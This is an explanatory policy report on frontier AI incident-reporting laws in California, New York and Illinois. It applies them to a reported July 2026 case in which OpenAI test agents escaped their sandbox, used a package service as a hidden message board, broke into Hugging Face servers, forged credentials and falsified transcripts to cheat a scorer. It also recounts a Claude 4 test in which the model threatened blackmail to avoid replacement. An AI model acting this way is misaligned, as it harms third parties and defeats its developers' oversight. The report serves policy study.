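# Mandatory incident reporting by frontier AI developers as a source of evidence for policy

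## Why would anyone expect incident reports to change AI policy?

Mandatory incident reporting for frontier AI legally requires the companies that build the most capable AI models to tell a public authority when certain dangerous events occur, usually within days. California enacted such a requirement in 2025 in Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act.

The American state laws apply to *frontier models*, which are general-purpose models trained using more than 10^26 (a hundred trillion trillion) computing operations. A company that trains one is a *frontier developer*. If its annual revenue is also above $500 million, it is a *large frontier developer* and has heavier duties. The companies behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are familiar examples.

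Legislators imposed the reporting duty for an ordinary regulatory reason, so that an agency would learn of problems early enough to act on them. Some people who work on AI safety also hope that a report will one day describe an AI system acting against its developers' wishes, in terms that no minister can dismiss, and that governments will then treat the danger as real.

### Misalignment and legible evidence

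A model is *misaligned* when it pursues aims, or uses means, that its developer did not intend and would not accept. *SB 53* (2025), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill for California legislators, describes an old case that is one of the clearest. Dario Amodei, now head of the AI company Anthropic, was developing a system that taught itself to play a boat-racing video game. The system's goal was to score points. It found that it could score more by driving in circles in a harbour, hitting other boats and catching fire, than by winning the race.

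The boat-racing system was good at what its training rewarded, but its training rewarded the wrong thing. A chatbot that cites a nonexistent court case when a lawyer asks for precedents also does something its developer doesn't want, but that is a malfunction, because the chatbot has simply got the answer wrong. The difference matters because greater competence tends to reduce errors like the chatbot's but may well make the boat-racer's problem worse, since a more capable system finds more loopholes.

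Official vocabulary blurs this distinction. The committee borrows a category of "malfunction risks" that covers false answers, bias and loss of human control over a model, and describes them all as a misalignment between what a model does and what it is for. Safety researchers use "misaligned" more narrowly, for the boat-racer but not the chatbot.

People also hope that incident reports will be evidence that non-specialists can understand. In *Legible vs Illegible AI Safety Problems*, Wei Dai (2025) called a safety problem legible if it is obvious or understandable to company leaders and government policymakers, and illegible if it is obscure or falls in a common blind spot. By extension, evidence is legible if a non-specialist can understand it and it is hard to explain away.

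Evidence can be easy to understand and still easy to dismiss. The committee also describes an experiment from the safety documentation for Anthropic's Claude 4 models. Researchers let the model know that it would soon be replaced and that the engineer in charge of replacing it was having an extramarital affair. The model indicated that it intended to blackmail the engineer. Anyone can understand blackmail, but this episode is easy to dismiss because the researchers built the situation and no real engineer was under threat. The committee itself notes that such behaviour had appeared in research settings. Mandatory incident reports could add to existing laboratory tests by documenting the same conduct during ordinary work, which would be much harder to dismiss.

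### The evidence dilemma and the California report

California turned to incident reporting after Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding bill, in September 2024. SB 1047 would have required developers to have safety protocols before training, be able to shut a model down completely, and use outside auditors. Newsom agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, but he wanted any California-only approach to rest on empirical evidence. He then asked the scholars Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes to lead a working group on the question.

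*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) starts from an international scientific report on AI safety, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and written by 96 independent experts. That report describes an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early, on thin evidence, may impose measures that prove useless or unnecessary, but if it waits for strong evidence, it may be unprepared or too late to prevent harm, particularly if capabilities jump suddenly.

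The dilemma is most severe where experts disagree, as they do sharply about loss of control. Bommasani and colleagues place it, along with AI-enabled hacking and biological attacks, among the risks for which evidence is growing but still unclear. From the same partial evidence, some experts infer that such dangers are decades away and others that society-wide harm could arrive within months. A legislator without technical training has little basis for choosing between them. A properly documented incident could settle at least part of the disagreement, such as whether models outside a test ever deceive the people who run them, but not how much worse things will get.

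Policymakers have reason to seek evidence from frontier AI developers, who have most of it because they run the models before anyone else does. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that these companies hold the fullest information about what their models can do and what risks they carry. They draw a warning from two older industries. Tobacco companies confirmed in their own research that smoking was harmful, while they paid for public statements that stressed uncertainty. Energy companies modelled global warming fairly accurately but told the public that the projections were speculative. Bommasani and colleagues do not ascribe the same motives to AI companies, but they argue that an industry that knows more than its regulator and profits from the product is badly placed to decide alone what the public should hear.

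Tobacco also shows that policy can lag good public evidence by more than a decade. Independent studies linked smoking to lung cancer in the 1950s, and the US Surgeon General endorsed the link in 1964. The first federal rule, in 1966, required only one mildly worded line of warning on cigarette packets. Meanwhile, the industry manufactured doubt about the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues conclude that transparency is not enough by itself and that companies' claims need independent checks.

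Under a "trust but verify" approach, governments trust developers, who have the expertise, to assess risks and publish their findings, while independent evaluators, whistleblowers and incident reports give outsiders a way to check them. For incident reporting, the working group favoured a hybrid system, mandatory for developers and voluntary for users.

SB 53 adopted much of this design. Large developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risk, which the state laws define as a risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident. The law protects employees who report dangers. Every frontier developer must report *critical safety incidents*, which the law defines by four categories, to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) within 15 days of discovery, and members of the public may report them too. The Assembly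 Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection said the reports should help catch potential harms before they become catastrophes and narrow the knowledge gap between industry and regulators, so that decision-makers know what the technology is doing. The expectation that reports will inform policy is therefore part of the law's rationale.

To meet opponents' objections, legislators removed from SB 53 a requirement for independent audits from 2030 and limited some categories of incident to those that result in actual harm. With less outside verification, the law relies more on what companies report about themselves. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement the law, still describes it as an attempt to ease the evidence dilemma by generating evidence for later policies. The study adds that risks which had been hypothetical were documented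 during the law's first year, as models exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorised access to outside databases.

### From evidence to political will

People who write about AI safety strategy want more from evidence than the California working group did. They want it to make governments willing to slow AI development, jointly if possible.

*The current bottleneck is political will* (2026), by the head of the think tank CeSIA, summarises a scheme by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, that sorts possible futures by how hard the world tries to make AI safe. Plan D is roughly the present, in which perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to put safety measures in place. Plan A is a strong international agreement with real enforcement and a slowdown. According to the summary, Greenblatt tentatively put the risk of an AI takeover at about 45%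 under Plan D and about 7% under Plan A, and he has since lowered his estimate of the reduction. These are one researcher's guesses, and the exact figures are not reliable. The important claim is that political will makes AI safer, both by getting known precautions adopted and by allowing more time to develop new ones.

The most popular proposal for raising political will is to catch an AI behaving in a misaligned way. The CeSIA post concedes that a clear case would do more than any realistic number of meetings with ministers, but doubts that the evidence would come in a form decision-makers could understand. Transformer's *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* offers a milder version of the idea: it recommends having policies ready for when an incident revives official interest.

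Game theory gives this expectation some support. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, asks whether two rival countries are bound to race towards superhuman AI. He supposes that the chance of human extinction is 50% if your country builds it first, 60% if the rival does, and eventually 10% if both hold back. If the rival races, you should race too, since your winning is both safer and better for you. But if the rival holds back, racing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk, so holding back may well be the better choice. Mutual restraint can then be stable without enforcement.

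Evidence can change policy by changing how officials estimate risk, as some invented payoffs illustrate. Let a world that your country leads be worth 1 to you, extinction 0, and a shared world *m*. Suppose the rival holds back, and the risk of extinction is 50% if you race and 10% if you don't. Racing is then worth 0.5 and restraint 0.9*m*, so restraint is better whenever *m* is above about 0.56. An official who thinks misalignment is mostly science fiction might put the two risks at 5% and 1%. Racing is then worth 0.95 and restraint 0.99*m*, so restraint is better only when *m* is above about 0.96. With the same values and the same rival, an official whose *m* is between 0.56 and 0.96 would hold back under the first estimate and race under the second. Convincing evidence of misalignment could move that official from the second estimate to the first. It would have to persuade both governments,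 though, because a government that doubts the danger has no reason to sign an agreement, and its rival then has no reason to wait. Carlsmith makes a similar point about actors who do not believe in the risk.

The most detailed account of such a change is a fictional scenario from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, describes how several "Mythos moments" (Claude Mythos is an Anthropic model whose abilities drew wide official attention in 2026) persuade the US government that it is losing control of events. The president then offers China joint regulation of AI. The forecasters worked hard to make China's consent believable, but they simply assumed that the US government would use good judgement. The scenario therefore shows what alarming evidence could lead to under a wise government, and gives no reason to think that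 governments will respond this way.

One advantage of legally required reports over a company's own announcements is that they are harder to dismiss as hype. After Mythos, ministerial staff asked the head of CeSIA whether it was all just hype. People naturally suspect this when a company publicises the power of its own product, but they have less reason to when the company had to file the report and would rather not have written it.

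The two hopes depend on different kinds of evidence. The California working group wanted a body of data, to which even dull reports contribute. The strategists need perhaps one vivid, well-attested case that reaches the right people. A reporting system could supply the data the working group wanted and never produce such a case.

### The reporting chain

An incident report can affect policy only if every stage of the *reporting chain* succeeds. Someone must notice the event, the event must meet the legal definition of an incident, the company must file a report, an official must read it, the official's office must pass it on, and someone with power must act on it.

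This example uses invented figures to show how few misalignment events might reach legislators. Suppose that frontier models produce 100 such events in a year. Developers notice 60% of them, 5% of those meet the legal definition, developers file reports on 80% of those, and 25% of the filed reports reach legislators. The last step combines reading a report and passing it on. The first row of the table applies these percentages, and each of the other two rows changes one of them.

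| Invented case | Events | Noticed | Meet the definition | Filed | Reach legislators |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 100 | 60 | 3 | 2.4 | 0.6 |
| Companies file every reportable event | 100 | 60 | 3 | 3 | 0.75 |
| Definition catches 50% of noticed events | 100 | 60 | 30 | 24 | 6 |

With the starting figures, legislators hear of about one event every twenty months. Perfect compliance would shorten the wait to sixteen months, while a definition that covers half of the noticed events would shorten it to two. Even if companies noticed every event and filed every required report, and officials passed them all on, the original narrow definition would let through only 5 events a year, fewer than the 6 that the wider definition delivers with the other stages unchanged. Penalties for failing to file, which tend to attract attention in debates about compliance, act on the stage with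 the least room for improvement with these figures.

The percentages also affect one another. An office that receives 24 reports instead of 2.4 may pass on a smaller share, and if that share fell from 25% to 2.5%, the gain would vanish. A single case as plain as blackmail could also matter more than fifty obscure ones, and it might be the easiest to notice or the one that a company's lawyers worked hardest to argue fell outside the reporting rules. The true percentages are unknown, and the total number of events may never be known, because it includes events that nobody noticed.

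By early December 2026, California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act), Illinois (SB 315) and the European Union (the AI Act) had all passed laws requiring frontier AI developers to report incidents. Not all of these requirements apply yet; New York's takes effect on 1 January 2027.

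## Which events must be reported in California, New York and Illinois?

A frontier developer has to report an event only if it legally counts as a *critical safety incident*. California and New York define that term in the same words, as four categories of event. Three apply only once someone has been hurt or a catastrophe has happened. The fourth covers a model that deceives its own developer, and can require a report before there is any harm.

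### The four categories

*California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the enacted law in the online archive AGORA, contains these four categories. The wording below is slightly shortened, and the italicized names are not in the statute.

- *Weight theft*: unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or unauthorised alteration or removal of them, results in death or bodily injury.
- *Catastrophic harm*: harm results from the materialisation of a catastrophic risk.
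- *Loss of control*: loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
- *Deception*: a frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit this behaviour, and in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

The New York State Senate's *Section 1420 Definitions* (2026) has the same list. *Weights* are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone with a copy of them can run the model without its developer's permission.

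Catastrophic harm has the same threshold as catastrophic risk, which is 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage. The model must also have given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carried out, without meaningful human supervision, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it; or evaded the control of its developer or user. An unsupervised cyberattack by a model that injures nobody and does $900 million of damage is therefore not catastrophic harm, but it would be at $1.1 billion. The law does not count a fall in share prices toward that total.

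A developer has good grounds for thinking that this category excludes harm below those thresholds, because a catastrophic risk is by definition a risk of harm above them. Someone could still argue that smaller harm qualifies, because the category refers only to "harm" and does not repeat the figures.

The threshold for loss of control is much lower. One injury is enough, even a minor one. However, the law does not define loss of control. If a model that operates machinery misreads an instruction and someone is hurt, the developer may well claim that the model malfunctioned but remained under control.

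None of these three categories covers a *near miss*, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If a model escaped its developer's control for a week and engineers shut it down before anyone was hurt, the developer would have to report this only if the model had also deceived the developer.

### The five conditions for deception

Early warnings of misalignment therefore depend on the deception category, and an event must meet five conditions to fall within it.

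The model must use "deceptive techniques", which the law does not define. The boat-racing system was misaligned, but it acted openly and deceived nobody. An AI agent (a model that takes actions on a computer as well as producing text) might not qualify either if it broke through a security barrier without hiding what it was doing.

The deception must be directed against the developer. A model's lie to a customer, another company or the public does not count, however much damage it does.

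The deception must be aimed at subverting the developer's controls or monitoring. A coding agent that falsely tells its developer's engineers it has finished a job has deceived the developer without touching any control. The words "to subvert" also seem to require a purpose, which is hard to establish in a machine. If an agent deletes the log of its own commands, for example, it might be concealing what it did, or it might be carelessly following instructions to free up disk space. The surviving records could fit both explanations.

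The deception must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Developers run tests to find out whether a model will deceive them, and without this exemption they would have to consider reporting every test in which it did. The exemption covers only tests designed to elicit deception, so it does not apply if a model deceives its developer during a test of its chemistry knowledge. The same distinction is relevant to the attack that OpenAI's agents made on the company Hugging Face in July 2026.

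Finally, the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", which is the hardest condition to apply. Suppose an agent overspends its computing budget by $40 and falsifies the record that its monitors check. That appears to satisfy the other four conditions, but reasonable people could disagree about whether it shows a materially greater risk of fifty deaths. The $40 of computing endangers nobody, but a model that falsifies records over $40 might do the same over something important, where the same monitoring would be needed to catch it. The company decides first whether the condition is met.

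The law also gives no baseline for the increase. If the baseline is the developer's own latest risk assessment, a company that has already disclosed that its model sometimes conceals its actions could argue that another case is not an increase. The companies that had disclosed the most about the problem would then have the least to report.

### Five invented events

The table applies the California and New York definition to five hypothetical events. All of them involve frontier models.

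| Event | Reportable? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Thieves copy a model's weights. Nobody is hurt. | No | Weight theft requires death or bodily injury. |
| A model running equipment in a chemical plant ignores commands to stop, and one worker is burned. | Probably | One injury is enough if this is a loss of control. |
| A model doing a customer's bookkeeping moves $2 million to an account it has opened and lies to the customer about it. | No | The model deceived the customer and not the developer, and the loss is far below $1 billion. |
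| In a test built to see whether a model will switch off its monitoring, it does so and denies it. | No | The test was designed to elicit the behaviour. |
| A model doing research inside the company that built it copies its own weights to an outside server and falsifies the log that its monitors read. | Probably | This is deception, if the company accepts that it shows materially increased catastrophic risk. |

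As the last case shows, the duty also applies to models that a company has not released, including those in training or in internal use.

Neither company has to tell the government about the stolen weights or the stolen $2 million, though most people would want it to know. SB 53's whistleblower chapter uses a slightly wider definition that also counts weight theft leading to property damage. There, the definition only helps identify which employees are protected, so it does not widen the company's duty to report.

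### Deadlines, coverage and penalties

California and New York differ more in their procedures than in their definitions. New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) sets out New York's procedures, and New York State Senate's *A. 9449*, the bill that put the RAISE Act into its final form, sets the penalties and geographical scope.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
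| Who must report | Every frontier developer | Every frontier developer, for models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in New York |
| Who receives the report | Cal OES | An office within the Department of Financial Services (DFS) |
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| What starts the clock | Discovering the incident | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that support a reasonable belief that it has |
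| Imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority |
| Maximum penalty for failing to report | $1 million per violation, for large frontier developers only | $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, for large frontier developers only |
| Start date | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 |
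| Power to make rules on incident reporting | Only to accept equivalent federal requirements in place of the state's own | General rulemaking authority for the DFS office |

Illinois's law, SB 315, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, a trade news article, describes the Illinois requirements as similar to California's, with independent audits of safety compliance added. The deadline or the threshold of harm could still differ. An outside auditor might find an event that the company had missed or decided not to report.

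The New York law requires smaller frontier developers to report incidents, although news reports such as Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026) tend to describe it as applying only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. That threshold does apply to several of the heavier duties, including registration and published safety frameworks. Smaller developers that fail to report face no fine under either law. For a company above the threshold, a $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of revenue. A company that feared a damaging story more than a fine might decide not to report.

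New York's second trigger for the clock may matter more than its shorter deadline. Suppose that on 1 March engineers find falsified logs that support a reasonable belief that a reportable deception has occurred, and on 10 March the company's lawyers conclude that one has. In New York the report is due on 4 March. In California the 15 days run from discovery of the incident, and the company could argue that it discovered the incident only when its lawyers reached their conclusion. That would move the deadline from 16 March to 25 March, and a slower investigation would move it further. *New York RAISE Act*, a compliance guide in National Law Review, warns companies not to assume that they can wait for final confirmation in New York.

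Business groups objected that California's 15-day deadline was too short. In a letter printed by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade associations argued that a company may not know all the facts by then, and asked for at least 60 days to correct violations. Legislators did not grant the 60 days, but both states let a developer amend its report when it learns more, which answers much of the complaint about missing facts.

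Read literally, the 24-hour rule applies only when an event already counts as a critical safety incident and also poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. The committee's own example was a developer detecting that its model had helped to develop a bioweapon. If the weapon has not been released and nobody has been hurt, that event fits none of the four categories unless the model also deceived its developer. SB 53 therefore does not seem to require the call to the police that the committee had in mind.

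California's regulator, Cal OES, can do little about such gaps. It has no power to clarify what "loss of control" or "materially increased" means, though it may adopt regulations that let developers comply through federal reporting requirements that are at least roughly as strict. SB 53 also does not apply where federal law overrides it, or where it strictly conflicts with a developer's contract with a federal body.

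New York's regulator has more discretion. Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*, a law-firm briefing, says the DFS Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust (DIGIT) has rulemaking authority, which might extend to clarifying the definition. DIGIT has opened an online portal through which large frontier developers must register by 1 January 2027. National Law Review's guide, written after 17 November 2026, cites DFS guidance that sets a filing date for the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use, but mentions no DFS regulation on what counts as an incident. So as the law takes effect, companies can rely only on the wording of the statute.

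### How the definition became narrower

Legislators in both states first proposed broader reporting requirements. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to report several kinds of event if the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, the bill's term for a large-scale disaster. These included a model acting on its own in ways that no user had requested, the theft or escape of its weights, and a critical failure of the controls on it.

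New York's legislature passed nearly the same definition in June 2025. The original RAISE Act, as reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, defined a "safety incident" as either a known case of critical harm or one of four kinds of event that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The four were autonomous behaviour that no user had requested, theft or escape of weights, critical failure of technical or administrative controls, and unauthorised use of the model. These events could qualify without anyone being hurt and without proof that the model had deceived anyone. The definition also had no exemption for tests, so the fourth invented event above, in which the model switched off its monitoring during a test, might have qualified.

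SB 53 itself was broader in the summer of 2025. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection analysed a draft in July with the same four categories but fewer conditions:

- Weight theft counted whether or not anyone was hurt.
- Loss of control counted if it damaged someone's money or property, as well as if it caused injury.
- Deception of the developer counted outside a test designed to elicit it, with no need to show increased catastrophic risk.

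Under that draft, four of the five invented events would probably have been reportable, instead of two. The stolen weights would have counted outright. The stolen $2 million would have counted as property damage, if a model that steals from its user is considered out of control. The falsified log would have counted without any argument about fifty deaths.

The committee also wanted to add a fifth category, which would have required a developer to report the first time one of its models crossed a danger threshold the developer had set for itself, such as the ability to give expert help with a weapon. SB 53's author agreed to the change. This category would have produced reports before anything had gone wrong, which would have suited the final act's stated purpose of letting the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge. By September, the category was gone from the bill, which required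 developers to report weight theft and loss of control only if they caused death or bodily injury, and deception only if it involved materially increased catastrophic risk.

The committee's September analysis attributes the cuts to opponents' concerns, but it does not explain why a theft of weights should be reportable only if someone is harmed. Letters to the committee describe the opponents' general concerns. In July the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called the definition of catastrophic risk vague and said that it covered hypothetical scenarios. It objected in particular to including models that evade human control. It argued that without clear technical criteria, companies might be investigated for what a model might enable rather than "what it has demonstrably done".

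Opponents had complained that the bill relied on speculation about catastrophe. Requiring actual harm answers that objection, because an injury has demonstrably happened. The requirement also has practical benefits, since an agency that receives a report on every suspicious log file may stop reading them carefully, and companies that fear investigation over speculative risks may look less hard for problems. But the objection is a poor argument for the change to weight theft. Whether somebody has taken the weights is a question of fact, and it was one of the clearest tests in the July draft. In the deception category, the amendments made the test vaguer by adding the phrase about materially increased risk, so a company must speculate about catastrophe to decide whether it has to report deception.

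Supporters based their case on early knowledge of the risks. In July the Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and allied groups wrote that companies were managing them with no duty to tell the public how or to report serious incidents, and that the bill would produce more evidence about the risks. They described even the July list of incidents as tightly defined. Anthropic supported the September version, after the cuts. It preferred disclosure to the technical mandates of SB 1047, and argued that a legal duty would stop competing companies from cutting back their safety and disclosure programmes to gain an advantage. That argument applies to a narrow duty as well as a broad one, which may help explain why a developer could support the reduced bill.

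The supporters did not get most of the early warning they wanted. A thief who copies a model's weights can run it for months before anyone is hurt, and the developer has to report only after someone traces the injury back to the theft. A government would benefit much more from learning of the theft in the first two weeks than after the first death, because it could warn likely targets.

New York's definition changed through negotiation between the governor and the legislature. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original RAISE Act on 19 December 2025, but according to the law firm Davis Polk, her approval was conditional on amendments bringing it closer to California's law. The amendments, which she signed on 27 March 2026, replaced the original text with California's four categories. They also cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation and from $30 million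 to $3 million for repeat offences.

Hochul's stated reason was consistency. In the announcement carried as EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, she said the law created a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states while the federal government lagged behind. Companies that operate in both states do benefit from having one definition. Alex Bores, a sponsor of the bill, claimed in the same announcement that it went beyond SB 53 in significant ways and that New York had defeated last-minute attempts by "AI oligarchs" to destroy it. He is right about the deadline and the second trigger that starts the clock. But both laws require companies to report the same events, and New York gave up the wider definition that its legislature had passed.

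Either state could widen its definition of an incident again, but California has no regular process for recommending that. From 2027, its Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year and recommend updates, but only for "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department will therefore consider which companies the law should cover, but it has no mandate to consider which events they must report. From 2028, New York's office must publish an annual report that includes any changes it recommends to the act, which could include a new definition of an incident. Infobae reports that Hochul is considering additions sooner, including emergency shutdown mechanisms for models that act out of control.

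## Did California's law cover the OpenAI agents' attack on Hugging Face?

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from their test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for public use. Nobody had told them to do either. Cal OES, the California office that receives incident reports, later said that the attack fell below SB 53's reporting threshold, but the wording of the law leaves room for doubt.

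### The escape and the break-in

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a *sandbox*, an isolated virtual computer whose only outside connection was to an internal service supplying software packages. OpenAI (2026) said in its first public account that it had switched off the filters that normally block high-risk hacking so that it could measure the models' full ability. About 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which the public can use.

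The first signs of trouble came two months earlier, in training. According to OpenAI's technical report, on 12 May an agent that could not get a file it needed left a note in the package service asking other agents to upload the file. Other agents found such notes and added their own, and the package service became a message board for agents that OpenAI meant to keep apart. By 26 May some agents had also reached the internet. An internal team noticed some of this at about that time, but OpenAI acknowledges in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) that the leaders who handled the July response did not know about the message board or understand its importance.

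On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. On-call staff traced it to an ExploitGym run that was using the package service as a message board, and advised that the run could continue. On 4 July the agents' heavy traffic crashed the service. Engineers then found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it. They blocked the routes they knew about, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July.

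The next day agents set up a new message board and found another way onto the internet. On 10 July one of them found 14 Hugging Face user credentials exposed online. Between 11 and 13 July agents used credentials like these and flaws in Hugging Face's systems to run commands on dozens of its servers. They downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of internal data.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It shut the agents out, told law enforcement and, on 16 July, told the public. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) correctly described the attacker as an autonomous AI system but could not identify the model behind it. On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer checking on its own data. On 19 July an alarm flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own network. The next day OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files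 the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of them after the break-in. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

OpenAI initially said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That fairly describes the alarm on 19 July, but by then Hugging Face had detected the attack, stopped it and published a disclosure.

The attack is close to an ideal example of the legible evidence of misalignment that some people hope incident reports will bring out. OpenAI itself called the agents' actions "misaligned" with their tasks and described the incident as a "warning shot". In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, written for the Institute for Law and AI, Arnold and Llerena (2026) point out that people had sometimes dismissed earlier examples of AI cheating as contrived. This attack is hard to dismiss that way, because OpenAI had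 no reason to expect its agents to attack an uninvolved company.

### What investigators learned about concealment

OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises for six days to study the agents' behaviour. Their report, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, was published on 26 August by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, and Redwood Research. The researchers used AI tools to help examine about 1,300 transcripts, which record each agent's written reasoning and actions. About 1,200 agents had used the message board in the days around the attack, sending more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of these agents had joined in the attack.

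The agents were trying to cheat on the test. Many ExploitGym tasks are impossible to solve by the permitted method, and within hours the agents had worked out how to produce the expected answers anyway. But they had read the published paper about the test and inferred from it that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers reached by other methods. They therefore cooperated on ways to make cheating look legitimate, and attacked Hugging Face mostly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were reached, so the attack could not have improved the agents' scores.

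Some of this work involved falsifying records. At least 20% of the agents the researchers studied wrote of wanting to tamper with their transcripts. Some found a way to make a transcript show one command while the computer ran another, and at least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained false entries made this way. The false entries they found were small, obvious trials, but the researchers could not rule out that they had missed subtler ones.

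As far as the researchers could tell from the agents' written reasoning, the tampering was always meant to fool the automated scorer, not people. Greenblatt (2026), in a short summary of the report, wrote that agents "only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans". His example of the most serious cases was an agent that proposed a malicious code change and described it misleadingly. The agents also didn't try to alert a human to what was going on.

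### Did the agents deceive their developer?

Three of SB 53's four categories clearly do not apply. Nobody was hurt, and the damage was far less than $1 billion. OpenAI had lost control of its agents in the everyday sense, but the loss-of-control category requires death or bodily injury. Only the deception category, which has five conditions, might apply.

When Arnold and Llerena applied this category in July, they had little evidence beyond OpenAI's first account. They found it "far from clear" that the California, New York and Illinois laws covered the attack. The New York and Illinois laws were not yet in force, but Arnold and Llerena report that all three define a critical safety incident identically. The agents might have used deceptive techniques, since they tried to pass a test with stolen information. But perhaps they had simply used every means available, and nothing public at the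 time showed whether they had tried to hide what they did.

METR's findings largely settle that point, because an agent that makes its transcript show a command it did not run is using a deceptive technique in any ordinary sense of the words, even if it is only testing the method.

It is less clear whether the agents used these techniques against OpenAI. The company could argue that a model that fools an automated scorer is like a student cheating in an exam, and that nobody at OpenAI was the intended victim. Greenblatt's remark about humans supports this argument. But the statute's wording is "against the frontier developer", and the developer is a company, which runs the scorer and relies on its results. A student who feeds a false answer sheet into a marking machine deceives the school, even if no teacher sees the sheet. The transcripts were also OpenAI's own records of what its models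 had done.

The deception must also be aimed at subverting the developer's controls or monitoring. The agents subverted OpenAI's controls by leaving the sandbox, reaching the internet and communicating with agents they were supposed to be isolated from. But they did most of this by exploiting software flaws, not by deceiving anyone. The falsified transcripts were deceptive, but they were aimed at a scorer, and a company could argue that a scorer measures performance and does not monitor conduct. However, the agents imagined a scorer that would check transcripts for cheating, which is a form of monitoring. A court would have to decide whether a model can act "to subvert" monitoring that did not exist. The phrase seems to describe an aim, so an attempt may be enough.

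OpenAI's technical report describes an event that avoids this problem. On 26 June an agent gained administrator's rights over the package service by submitting a forged credential. A forged credential is a false claim about what one has permission to do, and the agent made this one to OpenAI's own system to get past OpenAI's own restrictions. This may be a better argument for coverage than the falsified transcripts. But much ordinary hacking involves forged or stolen credentials. If that always counts as deception, the word excludes very little, and OpenAI could reasonably say that legislators meant something narrower.

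The deception category covers only what a model does to its developer, so the break-in at Hugging Face matters here only as possible evidence of catastrophic risk. The argument about deception would be the same if the agents had broken every control at OpenAI and then stopped.

### Does the law exclude tests like this one?

*How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, published by the public broadcaster KQED in late July, gave a simpler reason why OpenAI had no duty to report. It said the law "expressly excludes" the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running. It also described the duty as covering only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, a description that omits the deception category.

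The statute's exclusion is much narrower. It applies to deception in "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior", and "this behavior" means deceiving the developer to subvert its controls. OpenAI designed ExploitGym to elicit hacking of the programs it assigned. Under the instructions, each agent had to use one particular flaw and would fail if it used another approach. OpenAI had also cut the agents off from the internet and from one another, which would make little sense if it wanted to see them attack other companies. Arnold and Llerena likewise thought that the attack arguably fell outside the exclusion.

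OpenAI could argue for a broader reading, that a hacking test elicits deceptive techniques because hacking often involves trickery. That reading would cover tricks played on the assigned target program, but it would not naturally cover forging credentials for OpenAI's package service or falsifying the record of what an agent had done.

The exclusion is even harder to apply to what happened in May. The agent that left the first note was trying to find a protein database file during a training run, and another early case came from a spreadsheet task. Neither was an evaluation of deception. The exclusion also appears only in the deception category, so if an escaped agent had injured someone, OpenAI could not have avoided reporting a loss of control by pointing out that it happened in a test.

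KQED may still have been right that OpenAI had no duty to report. But its reason, if correct, would affect far more than this case. A rule that excluded all evaluations would hide much of what a company's most capable models do during the months of training and testing before anyone outside can use them.

### Did the attack show a greater risk of catastrophe?

The last condition is that the deception occurs "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena thought this would be the hardest to meet. They accepted that a model able to hack on its own can do more damage, but said this is true of most improvements in capability. The attack caused limited financial harm and no injuries, so they considered it far from the mass casualties or billion-dollar losses that the law is meant to address.

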